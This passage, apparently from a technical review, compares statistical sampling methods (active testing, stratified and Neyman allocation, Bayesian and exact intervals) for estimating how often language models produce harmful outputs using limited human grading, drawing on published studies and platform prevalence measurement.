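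| Study | Pool | What a label shows | Labels used | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berrada and colleagues | 2,200 to 10,000 texts or questions | The correct class or answer | 1 to 400 | Uniform sampling |
| Liu and colleagues | 198 to 12,032 questions | The correct answer | 22 to 340 in the savings test | Uniform sampling |
| Cordero Encinar and colleagues | Seven benchmarks | The model's score on a question | One to the whole benchmark | Average of a random sample |
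| Kher and colleagues | 15 to 100 prompts | Whether one run passes | Up to 15 or 50 runs per prompt | Cycling through the prompts |
| Wu and colleagues | 4,273 to 67,218 items | A yes-or-no outcome | 2.5% to 25% of the pool | Uniform sampling |

### A cheap surrogate that never learns

Berrada and colleagues had Llama 2 and Gemma 3 models classify texts, for example as positive or negative film reviews. They chose which texts to label using a surrogate model's predictions of the correct class. Earlier versions of active testing retrained the surrogate as labels came in, which takes a lot of computation with large models. Berrada and colleagues instead put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt at the start and never updated it. The sampler favoured texts on which the surrogate and the model being tested disagreed, and LURE's weights corrected for the uneven sampling.

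Across four datasets, four versions of the target model and budgets of up to 400 labels, active sampling reduced squared error by a median of 32%. This is equivalent to saving about a third of the labels. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for a target with 70 billion, so the predictions need not take much compute.

They were estimating the model's average logarithmic loss. The loss on a text can be very large when the model is confident and wrong, so a few texts can dominate the average, and finding them helps a lot. A single answer can't dominate an accuracy estimate in this way, because it counts for at most one. Rare harm is in between, because each grade is 0 or 1 but 1% of the outputs account for the whole rate.

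One of the datasets has human hate-speech labels for 6,000 sentences from a white-supremacist forum. But people wrote the sentences, and the quantity estimated is how badly a model classifies them.

Berrada and colleagues also tried the regression-integral approach, which averages the surrogate's predictions over the pool. It did well on hate speech with one target model but much worse than LURE otherwise. Because the surrogate never changed, the estimate was a constant that labels could not improve. The result is therefore a poor test of a regression that learns from its grades, but it does show how inaccurate an estimate can be when it relies on a surrogate's predictions without correcting them.

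The clearest failure came from wrong labels. On film reviews, the 70-billion-parameter surrogate did badly at evaluating a target of the same size. Of the 136 reviews on which the target's loss was highest, 67% had the wrong label, and removing all 136 made the problem disappear. A good surrogate makes the same predictions as a good target on mislabeled reviews, so the sampler rarely picks them, and when it does, a large loss gets a large weight. The smaller surrogate did not have this problem. The equivalent in harm grading is a grader wrongly flagging an output that the judge rated safe with high confidence.

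A company would run the procedure only once, without knowing the true rate, so it also needs to estimate the likely error. Berrada and colleagues do this by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses. Their nominal 95% intervals for the squared error contained its true value 88% of the time.

### Why LURE failed on written answers

Liu and colleagues studied models that write out an answer instead of picking a class. In their method, a small model answers every question ten times. The method sorts the questions into five strata by "semantic entropy", which is higher when the ten answers differ more in meaning. People then label random questions from each stratum, labeling more where the small model seems less reliable.

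| Benchmark | Labels with uniform sampling | Labels with strata | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (images and text) | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving is 22.9%. A better allocation across these strata would have gained little more. On MMLU-Redux, the method's squared error averaged 83.7% of uniform sampling's over five budgets, about one percentage point more than with the true Neyman allocation, which is optimal. At 100 labels, the method's error appeared to be five points lower than the optimum's, so differences of a few points are probably noise.

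LURE did not beat uniform sampling on any of the four benchmarks. Liu and colleagues first scored questions by the small model's uncertainty about each successive word. This score can be high when the model has one likely answer but many ways to phrase it, which makes easy questions look hard. Modern models are also overconfident, so most scores fall in a narrow, low range, and the small model's scores only moderately match the large one's.

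They then ran LURE with the semantic entropy scores that had worked for the strata, and it still failed. They conclude that the weights caused the failure. If LURE happens to draw a question that the small model is confident about and the large model gets wrong, that question can dominate the estimate, as could the harmful recipes that the regression model scored as safe. In a stratified sample, every question in a stratum has the same weight, so a single overconfident score can't dominate the estimate.

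This explanation is convincing, but it is an argument more against very small sampling probabilities than against weighting. If half the draws were uniform, no LURE weight could exceed 2. The contrast with the classification results also suggests that LURE can work when the surrogate's uncertainty predicts the target's loss well.

The allocation rule would need changing before a company used it to estimate a harm rate. It gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size times (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75), where p measures how consistent the small model's answers are. The square root is never more than 0.5, so no stratum is sampled more than 1.67 times as heavily as another. That suits benchmarks, where proportional allocation is already close to the best. With the 80% judge and the true harm rates as p, the rule would send 31 of 1,000 grades to flagged outputs, for a savings factor of 1.9. The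 best number is 181, which would give a factor of 3.4.

Liu and colleagues used only questions with checkable answers because the noise in grading open-ended answers, which is also present in harm grading, could hide the errors they wanted to measure.

### The estimand-directed rule on human safety labels

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the original proposal. It combines a Gaussian process with the regression-integral estimate and the estimand-directed rule. Four of its nine datasets have human safety labels: DICES (conversations), DIVE (generated images), Civil Comments (online comments) and ToxicChat (chatbot conversations).

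However, they estimate the error rate of the model under test as a safety classifier, not a harm rate. The model scores 1 on an item if it disagrees with the human label and 0 if it agrees, so its average score is its error rate.

The table gives the error, in percentage points, of the estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash after 1% of each dataset was labelled. The experiments tested two main kinds of feature: an embedding of the text or image, and the scores other models received on the same item.

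| Method | DICES | DIVE | Civil Comments | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, random items | 10.0 | 10.8 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Other models' scores, random items | 6.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| Other models' scores, directed rule | 6.7 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Tuned embeddings, random items | 7.8 | 9.1 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Tuned embeddings, directed rule | 25.3 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| Raw embeddings, random items | 10.5 | 7.8 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
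| Raw embeddings, directed rule | 17.8 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 12.5 |

With other models' scores as features, the regression helped a great deal, and the directed rule usually helped further. The directed rule beat random selection on seven of the nine datasets and roughly tied on the other two, DICES and ToxicChat. With embeddings as features, it did worse than random selection in five of the table's eight comparisons.

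This is a problem for the company, which would mostly have embeddings. To use the better features, it would need human grades of several other models' answers to the same prompts. A developer that regrades a fixed test set at each release might have these grades, but nobody has them for new prompts.

These figures are also very noisy. One percent of DICES is three or four conversations. The errors for random items are averages over five runs, but the directed rule has only one figure per dataset and no reported spread, so an error of 0.2 points could be partly luck. Huang and colleagues report that their method needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples than other methods to get within one point of the truth. With other models' scores as features, it often reached that accuracy after one or two labels. An estimate based on one label is mostly a prediction from other models' scores, and the prediction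 fails if those models are unlike the new one. Choosing the wrong models to learn from made the error up to 100 times larger.

Cordero Encinar and colleagues tested the same method on seven other benchmarks, without the safeguard that withholds an estimate when too few similar models are available. It was less accurate than the plain average of a random sample in 23 of 24 settings. Their accuracy measure gives extra weight to errors made after much of the benchmark has been labelled, which penalises a method built for tiny budgets. They attribute part of the inaccuracy to the fact that the method averages predicted scores even for questions whose actual scores are known, so its estimate can stay wrong however many labels are collected.

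### How much of the gain comes from choosing

A sampling method can be more accurate than a plain average because it uses predictions or because it chooses better items. Cordero Encinar and colleagues' method, BayesAME, groups questions by which reference models answered them correctly, assumes that a new model will do similarly on similar groups, and picks the question expected to be most informative about the average score. When the target is a single average, this is the estimand-directed rule. To separate the effect of prediction from the effect of item choice, they also ran a version that keeps the statistical model but picks questions at random.

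When answers were scored right or wrong, the random version had 10% to 35% less error than the plain average. Choosing the questions reduced the error by a further 5% to 13% in 5 of 12 settings and did nothing in the other 7. In those 7, BayesAME switched to random selection because many questions had identical patterns of right and wrong answers from the reference models. Active selection could make the estimate worse there, because the new model may get one question right and another wrong even when the reference models' results on both were the same. The errors are root-mean-square errors, so a 13% reduction saves roughly 24% of the labels.

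Selection helped more when the score was the probability that the model gave to the right answer. On MMLU-Pro, with new models similar to the reference models, predictions cut the error by 38% and selection cut it by another 23%. Selection might also help more when graders rate severity on a scale than when they only answer yes or no.

For rare harm, most of the saving should instead come from choosing which outputs to grade, since nearly all of it did with the 80% judge. This choice accounts for less of the saving on benchmarks because they have fewer easy items to skip.

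Adding prompt embeddings to BayesAME's regression model brought no tangible improvement over using the reference scores alone. Models designed for yes-or-no scores did worse than treating the scores as Gaussian, and Huang and colleagues got a similar result with Gaussian process classification. Both groups attribute this at least partly to the approximations that such models need. Failures were common in these benchmarks, which makes constant noise a tolerable assumption. A proper yes-or-no model could therefore still be worthwhile at a harm rate of 1%, but the company shouldn't assume that it will be.

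### Counting prompts above a threshold

Kher and colleagues report larger savings, but they count model runs rather than human grades, and they estimate a different quantity. They run each prompt many times to estimate how many prompts have a pass rate above a threshold, for example how many of 100 harmful requests a model refuses more than 95% of the time. At each step, they choose the prompt whose next run should most reduce the variance of that count.

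With a threshold of 0.9, the rule needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than cycling through the prompts on two sets of agent tasks (15 household chores in a simulated home and 27 web-research questions). The saving comes largely from the threshold, because after a few failures a task's pass rate is clearly below 0.9 and more runs of it wouldn't improve the count of tasks that meet the threshold. A prompt with a 50% chance of harm is just as easy to classify as below 0.9, but its grades vary the most, so more runs of it would still improve an estimate of the average harm rate.

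On JailbreakBench, a set of requests that a model should refuse, the saving depended entirely on the threshold:

| Threshold for the refusal rate | Saving in runs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.6 | 72% |
| 0.7 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 54% |
| 0.95 | 0% |

GPT-4o mini refused nearly all of the 100 requests almost every time. Under the weak prior, it takes about 9 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a refusal rate is above 0.8, and nearly 40 to be equally sure that it is above 0.95. At the lower threshold, the rule can quickly settle most requests and spend its remaining runs on the doubtful ones. At 0.95, almost every request needs the same long series of runs, so there is nothing to reallocate. (At 0.9, the rule never reached and held the accuracy that cycling achieved with the full budget.)

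In this experiment, the researchers searched for standard refusal phrases and read the remaining responses themselves to confirm that they were relevant and not refusals. But a refusal label isn't a harm grade, since a model can comply with a harmful request and still give a useless answer.

The savings on agent tasks also depend on the reference used to measure error. Kher and colleagues used the estimate that their Bayesian model would give after seeing every stored run. By that measure, cycling had 3.4 times the error of their rule on the web questions after an average of ten runs per prompt. When they instead counted the prompts whose observed pass rate was above the threshold, the ratio fell to 1.11, and on the household tasks it fell from 3.0 to 1.02. They note that this second reference is noisy, with only 20 runs per prompt. Even so, most of the measured saving on these tasks is in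 reaching the Bayesian model's final estimate sooner.

### When learning from labels makes the estimate worse

Wu and colleagues give the best evidence on when adaptive sampling fails. They tested Pro-Active Inference, which draws from the whole pool and updates its predictions after every label, on seven datasets at ten budgets each. (They excluded an eighth, on credit-card fraud, because the intervals missed the true value too often.)

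The method beat uniform sampling at every budget on five datasets: personal income, protein structure, malware and two collections of language-model benchmarks. It did worse than uniform sampling at every budget on the other two, which concern whether a compound inhibits HIV and whether a survey respondent has lost money to an online scam.

The wins may be smaller than they look because the baseline is less precise than the plain fraction of positive labels. Wu and colleagues decide independently at random whether to label each item, then divide the number of positive labels by the planned number of labels, not the actual number. If θ is the true average, this multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − θ) compared with a sample of fixed size. When half the outcomes are positive, the variance doubles, so a method could show a savings factor of 2 without being any better than a fixed-size sample. At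 a 1% harm rate, the variance increases by only about 1%. The weaker baseline also makes the two losses more serious.

To explain the pattern, the researchers computed two diagnostics for each dataset. The initial variance ratio compares two ways of spending the same budget before any learning takes place:

initial variance ratio = variance of the uniform estimate / variance of the corrected estimate with the starting model

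A ratio above 1 means that the average of the model's errors is easier to estimate than the average of the outcomes. The ratio depends on both how good the predictions are and whether the sampler draws more from where the errors are. In the running example, the ratio would be about 2.8 if the model had learned the true harm rates of flagged and unflagged outputs and the company used the researchers' settings, with half of the sampling uniform. Across the seven datasets, the ratio correlated strongly with the actual gain over uniform sampling.

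The other diagnostic measures whether learning an item's label improves the model's predictions, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes. For each item that the sampler might draw first, the researchers update the model on its label and compute the percentage change in the Brier score on all the other items. They average these changes, weighted by each item's chance of being drawn. A negative average means the predictions improved.

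This second diagnostic separated the cases where Pro-Active Inference beat two simpler competitors from those where it lost. One competitor, prediction-powered inference, samples uniformly and uses the updated model only in the estimate. The other, the prediction-powered active testing of Ashouritaklimi and colleagues, uses the updated model only to choose items. Pro-Active Inference uses it for both, so a bad update worsens both its choice of items and its estimate. Updating was possible on six datasets. The first update improved predictions on three of them, and Pro-Active Inference beat both competitors on those three at most budgets. The update made predictions worse on the other three (malware, HIV and scams), and Pro-Active Inference lost to both competitors on them.

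A perfect split of six datasets would happen by chance one time in 20, so the correlation alone is suggestive. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Wu and colleagues reran Pro-Active Inference with its model frozen and left the competitors unchanged. On the three datasets where learning had helped, Pro-Active Inference had beaten both competitors but now lost to both. On the other three, it now beat prediction-powered inference, which it had lost to before. It also now beat active testing on scams and at six of ten budgets on HIV, and lost to it by less on malware.

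The updates were quick single steps after each label, and a full refit every hundred labels might have worked better. But updating seems riskier for harm grades than for most of these datasets, because nearly all the labels would be "harmless" and each rare exception could change the model a lot.

Both diagnostics require every label in the pool, so the researchers could compute them only afterwards. They suggest approximating the diagnostics from a pilot or from similar data. For rare harm, a small pilot would contain too few harmful outputs, so data from an earlier release would be more useful if the two models' harms are similar.

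### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have applied an estimand-directed sampling rule to human grades of harmful model outputs and compared the resulting harm-rate estimate with one from uniform sampling. The closest experiments each lack at least one of these elements.

*ProEval* uses the rule and human safety labels, but it estimates a classifier's errors. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives harmful answers by repeatedly sampling its responses to each of 313 harmful requests, but an automated judge labels them. The study also looks for rare harmful answers to a given request, whereas the company needs to find them across a large log of ordinary requests.

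Li and colleagues tested their robust method on human annotations of text, including judgements of how polite online requests are. The method avoided the wide intervals that often resulted from sampling according to GPT-4o's stated confidence. As in harm grading, people made subjective judgements about texts, but the texts weren't model outputs.

Shen and colleagues' test on SafeRLHF used unsafe model answers, but the version of their method that chose where to collect labels also used a different estimator, so its lower error can't be attributed to the choice of labels.

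A direct test would be to grade a large random sample of ordinary traffic, hide the grades, and replay each method on the sample, but this would be expensive. At a harm rate of 1%, 20,000 graded outputs would contain only about 200 harmful ones. Grading all 20,000 would cost about $8,000 at the crowdworker price for the pronoun task and $840,000 at the specialist price.

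## Rare harms

Some harms in a deployed model are far rarer than the 1% in the running example, and measuring them takes many more grades. In OpenAI's production traffic, GPT-5.4 produced harassment in about 63 of every 100,000 replies. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, explains how YouTube estimates the share of videos that break its rules, and says that keeping the relative error to 20% or less requires roughly 100 positive labels. To find 100 harmful outputs, uniform sampling would need about 10,000 grades at a harm rate of 1% and about 158,000 at GPT-5.4's harassment rate.

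Better sampling can also save more grades when harm is rarer. If a judge catches 80% of the harm and 40% of its flags are right, Neyman allocation cuts the number of grades needed by a factor of 3.4 at a harm rate of 1% and 4.4 at 0.1%. As the rate falls further, the factor approaches 5, which is 1 divided by 0.2, the share of harm that the judge misses. For a judge that catches 95% of the harm, the factor approaches 20. At very low rates, so few outputs are flagged that grading them uses little of the budget, and nearly all the remaining error comes from harm that the judge missed.

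Unfortunately, a sample can easily contain none of that missed harm. The usual formulas then give a low rate with a narrow interval.

### When graders find no harm

Suppose the company grades 1,000 outputs picked uniformly at random and finds none harmful. The standard formula then gives a harm rate of zero with a margin of error of zero, even though some of the ungraded outputs could be harmful.

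A better limit comes from asking how high the rate could be without making such a clean sample surprising. If the true rate is p, the chance of n harmless grades in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, use the same formula for repeated runs of a single prompt. Setting it to 5% and solving for p gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

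because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 1,000 harmless grades, the company can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 0.3%.

The 3/n rule assumes that harmful outputs were as likely to be graded as any others, and active sampling breaks this assumption. If all 1,000 grades go to the 2,000 outputs that the judge flagged, finding no harm gives no information about the other 98,000. If 900 grades go to flagged outputs and 100 to unflagged ones, finding no harm still allows a rate as high as 2.9%, because all the harm could be among the unflagged outputs. With the Neyman split of 181 flagged and 819 unflagged, the upper limit is 0.36%, slightly higher than under uniform sampling.

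Tiny sampling probabilities are even worse. The 10,000 recipe answers each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being graded, so there is a 37% chance that none of them is graded. A sample with no harmful answers is therefore compatible with every recipe being harmful and a harm rate of 10%.

If the company makes a share ε of its draws uniformly at random, the upper limit on the harm rate after n harmless grades is about 3/(εn), however it chooses the rest. For 1,000 harmless grades, the limit is 0.6% if half the draws are uniform and 3% if a tenth are. The model's confidence that the rarely sampled outputs are safe is not a good reason for the company to claim a lower limit, because the grades are supposed to test that confidence.

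### The credit-card fraud experiment

Wu and colleagues found that estimates can go wrong when positives are rare but not absent. They saw this in a dataset they left out of their comparisons, which has 142,404 credit-card transactions, 223 of them (0.16%) fraudulent. They fitted a logistic regression to a separate set of transactions, then used each method to estimate the fraud rate from labels on 2.5% of the pool, or about 3,560 transactions. The table shows how often, over 1,000 runs, the true rate fell inside intervals meant to contain it 95% of the time.

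| Method | How it chose transactions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | Equal chances | 92.1% |
| Prediction-powered inference | Equal chances | 92.1% |
| Active statistical inference (sequential) | Model's uncertainty | 82.0% |
| Pro-Active Inference | Model's uncertainty | 64.6% |
| Prediction-powered active testing | Model's predictions | 63.4% |

Uniform sampling's intervals miss the true rate slightly too often because it finds few frauds. It finds 5.6 on average and has about an 8% chance of finding two or fewer, in which case the usual interval ends below the true rate. Prediction-powered inference used the same regression model in its estimate and did no worse than uniform sampling, so the much larger failures probably come from using the model to choose what to label.

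Wu and colleagues suspect that the intervals can be too narrow because the initial model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability of fraud below 1%. A sampler guided by the model can give these transactions a low chance of selection. If it draws one, the estimate rises sharply and the large weighted error widens the interval. If it draws none, the estimate is too low, and the interval is too narrow because the sample does not reveal the model's error. They also suspect that the normal approximation behind all these intervals is unreliable with so few positives.

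They didn't test this explanation directly, but it is plausible given the numbers. All three actively sampled methods gave uniform sampling half the weight, so a fraud that looked completely safe still had about half its uniform chance of selection, or 1.25%. If all 39 looked that safe, a run would miss all of them 61% of the time, compared with 37% for uniform sampling. Each one it found would count as 80 frauds, more than a third of the true total.

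Wu and colleagues compare methods by the width of their intervals, the usual measure of success. That measure would have hidden the problem, because when the sampler misses the difficult frauds, the resulting narrow interval looks like a gain in efficiency. On their other seven datasets, coverage was close to 95%.

### A harmful group that the judge scores as safe

The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose the 200 harmful outputs that the 80% judge misses all explain how to secretly read a partner's messages. The assistant wrote them as warm relationship advice, and the judge rates them as safe as recipes. The company trusts its judge, so it uses 800 grades on the 2,000 flagged outputs and 200 on a random sample of the 98,000 unflagged ones. Each graded output in that sample represents 490 unflagged outputs.

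| | Group missed | One case found |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this happening | 66% | 27% |
| Harm among flagged outputs, as a share of the pool | 0.80% | 0.80% |
| Harm among unflagged outputs, as a share of the pool | 0% | 0.49% |
| Estimated harm rate | 0.80% | 1.29% |
| Usual 95% interval | 0.75% to 0.85% | 0.33% to 2.25% |

The true rate is 1%, and the estimate is right on average. But two times in three, the company gets a narrow interval that excludes the true rate. Finding a single case makes the interval 18 times as wide, so anyone who didn't know the true rate would probably prefer the narrow, incorrect interval.

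This split has about the same variance as uniform sampling, so the variance does not reveal the poor coverage. The next table compares this split with others, using the usual interval for every split.

| Sampling | Total grades | Chance of missing the group | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,000 | 13% | 93% |
| 800 flagged, 200 unflagged | 1,000 | 66% | 34% |
| Neyman (181 flagged, 819 unflagged) | 1,000 | 19% | 84% |
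| Neyman (507 flagged, 2,293 unflagged) | 2,800 | 1% | 92% |

With 1,000 grades, Neyman allocation has the lowest variance, but its intervals cover the true rate less often than those from uniform sampling. Its estimate depends heavily on the harmful outputs found among the unflagged ones, and the expected number of these is less than two. The estimate from uniform sampling depends on about ten harmful outputs, all weighted equally.

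### Making the interval honest

A minimum sampling probability is necessary, but the fraud experiment shows that it isn't sufficient, even when half of all draws are uniform. It limits how much weight an unexpected harmful response can get, but the sample may still contain none.

Auditing a uniform random sample of the outputs that the judge did not flag addresses the problem more directly. The company reports the audit's result separately, for example "none of 819 randomly chosen unflagged outputs was harmful, so harm that the judge missed could be up to 0.36% of the pool". This result doesn't depend on a regression model or any assumption about the judge, and an outside auditor can easily check it. In a stratified design, the audit needs no extra grades because it can use those already collected in the unflagged stratum.

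The audit has to be large. It needs about 1,470 grades to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 200 hidden outputs. To show that missed harm is below 0.1% of the pool, it needs about 2,900 grades, with no harmful outputs found among them. A few hundred grades are too few for either purpose, however good the judge is.

Focusing the audit on prompts that seem most likely to fail might help a little. Broadwater and Broadwater ran 5,694 test prompts five times each, took those that had produced no unsafe answer, and ranked them by their text and by embeddings, using the first runs' results on other prompts. They then checked which of the ranked prompts failed at least once in 150 further runs. The top tenth of the ranking held 25.4% of the prompts that failed for the model Qwen 2.5 7B and 18.7% for Gemma 3n E4B, against the 10% expected from a random choice. For Qwen, ranking prompts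 by their similarity to known failures did almost as well.

So a company could grade more of the unflagged outputs that resemble harm it has already found. But about three quarters or more of the hidden failures were outside the top tenth, and a ranking like this is least likely to find a kind of harm that graders have never seen. It should add to the uniform audit, not replace it. (An automated judge also supplied the failure labels, and in a check on 200 responses it caught 76% of the failures that a human marked.)

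Better intervals stop the company from claiming too much, although they don't find any missed harm. An exact binomial interval uses the actual probabilities of each count instead of a normal approximation. With no harmful outputs among 200 unflagged grades, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 1.8%, so the upper limit for the whole pool rises from 0.85% to about 2.6%. The weak Bayesian prior, applied to each group, gives an estimate of 1.04% and an upper limit of about 2.0%. Both ranges include the true rate and are much wider than the original interval, which made the estimate look far more precise than it was.

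When a group has no positives, the Bayesian upper limit depends heavily on the prior. With the weak prior, which is worth half a harmful output and half a harmless one, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 2.5/n. A prior worth a fifth of each lowers it to 1.5/n. The exact method gives 3.7/n. (The 3/n rule is lower than 3.7/n because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side.) An auditor might reasonably insist on the exact method because it doesn't let the company choose a favourable prior.

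Exact intervals are simple only when every output in a stratum has the same chance of selection. If each output has its own probability, two harmful outputs can have very different weights, and the number found no longer determines the estimate. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study this problem at Waymo in *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation*. They model the weighted total with a compound Poisson distribution, in which both the number of events and the size of each event's contribution are random. A few strata seem preferable to individually tuned probabilities for harm grading, because they give up little precision and make the intervals much easier to justify.

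A larger budget is the simplest remedy and perhaps the most reliable. With 2,800 grades, the company would find about five of the hidden outputs on average, and the usual interval's coverage rises to 92%. Wu and colleagues describe the undercoverage on the fraud data as severe at the smallest budgets, which fits this pattern, although they give no figures for larger budgets. The budget is best planned around how many harmful outputs graders will find where the judge expects none, because that number can be close to zero even when the total number of grades is large.

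### How online platforms measure violating content

Social media companies have faced this problem for years. They call the harm rate prevalence and usually count views, not posts. Facebook (2019) explains that content does harm when people see it, and that some posts spread widely while others are never seen. An assistant's answer usually has one reader, so a company measuring a harm rate can normally give every output equal weight.

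*Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found only three platforms that published prevalence figures: Facebook, YouTube and Snap. Facebook said it labelled a sample of the content people saw, but its exact method was unclear. Its parent company, Meta, says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that its next reports will reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence.

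In *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (2020), Torabi, Arora and colleagues at Facebook estimate how much violating content remains on a large, unnamed social network after automated removal. A classifier scores every item, and people label about 1,000 items a day for each of hundreds of policies. For some policies, only one item in 100,000 breaks the rules, and many days pass without a violation in the sample. For these policies, the network reports the upper end of a 95% interval to regulators instead of a best guess.

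Their method is a regression-integral estimate with the classifier's score as its only feature. They divide the scores into ranges, estimate the violation rate in each, and average the rates, weighted by the number of items in each range. One version estimates each range separately, while the other uses Gaussian process classification to link neighbouring ranges. Robins and Ritov's objection largely doesn't apply to this method, because it has a single input that also guides the sampling.

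Torabi and colleagues compared both versions with the bootstrap, which resamples the labelled items many times and measures how much the estimate varies. If the labelled items include no violations, every resample gives an estimate of zero, so the bootstrap's upper limit is too low. They ran the comparison on real classifier scores, with labels simulated from curves that experts had fitted by hand to past data. For a policy with 3 violations per 10,000 items, the bootstrap limit was far too low with fewer than 20,000 labels. The Bayesian limits were somewhat too high in that range, which is the safer error, and their coverage was close to the intended level with more labels.

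A second policy had 26 violations per 10,000 items but needed more labels, because the violation rate varied more across scores. No method was accurate with 30,000 labels. The Bayesian methods were accurate with 50,000, and the bootstrap needed at least 100,000. These are far more grades than a company could realistically pay clinicians for.

The paper ends with an idea similar to the proposal for active harm-rate estimation. Because the Gaussian process shows where the violation rate is most uncertain, the network could send graders more items from those score ranges. Torabi and colleagues expected this to give more precise estimates with fewer labels, but left it for future work.

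Dobi and colleagues describe Pinterest's sampling rule, which picks items with probability proportional to

views × (risk score + ε)

where ε is a small constant that keeps items with low scores in the running. Across three policies, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times what sampling by views alone produced. With a language model supplying most of the labels, Pinterest can afford daily samples of 10,000 to 100,000 items.

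The paper's simulations show how easily a company can rely too much on the risk score. In an artificial population where 0.5% of items broke the rules, using the score narrowed the interval by about 46%, as much as collecting 3.4 times as many labels would. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the plain score, because a few violations with low scores then had very large weights.

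Pinterest also monitors the effective sample size, which measures how much information is lost because the weights are uneven. It equals the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. But when Dobi and colleagues made the simulated risk score much less accurate, the interval widened by 63% while the effective sample size barely changed. This measure depends only on the weights and can't show that a sample contains too few violations, so Pinterest also tracks the number of violations found. It also sends a random part of each sample to human reviewers, and experts recheck the few items that most influence a suspicious rise.

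### Sampling many outputs from one prompt

Another line of work, which includes *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimates how often a model would answer one fixed prompt harmfully. A single answer to a prompt can be a misleading guide to that rate. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of the paper's 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

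The paper's method alters the model's internal activations to make harmful answers common. It then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. Its estimates matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep the original model but change how they allocate its computing time. They pause partly written answers, group them by signs of where they are heading, and continue more of those that might turn harmful and fewer of the rest. They adjust the answers' weights at each step, which keeps the estimate unbiased however they group the answers.

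Both methods reduce the number of generations needed, but not the number of human grades. Their estimates are unbiased only for the rate at which an automated judge or scoring model would classify answers as harmful. Neither method estimates how often harmful requests arrive.

These estimators can also miss rare events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies the chance that a random input makes a small language model produce a particular word, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Methods that search for triggering inputs often find none and return an estimate of zero. Some common error measures are undefined at zero, so Parulekar and Liu propose one that stays finite and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. A company choosing between methods for estimating a harm rate might also want to penalise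 underestimates more heavily.

Repeated sampling matters much less for a harm rate over many prompts. In Broadwater and Broadwater's tests, the judge called 7.50% of Qwen's answers unsafe with five runs per prompt and 7.54% with 150. The extra runs did find more prompts that could fail, as the number with at least one unsafe answer about doubled, from 771 to 1,554.
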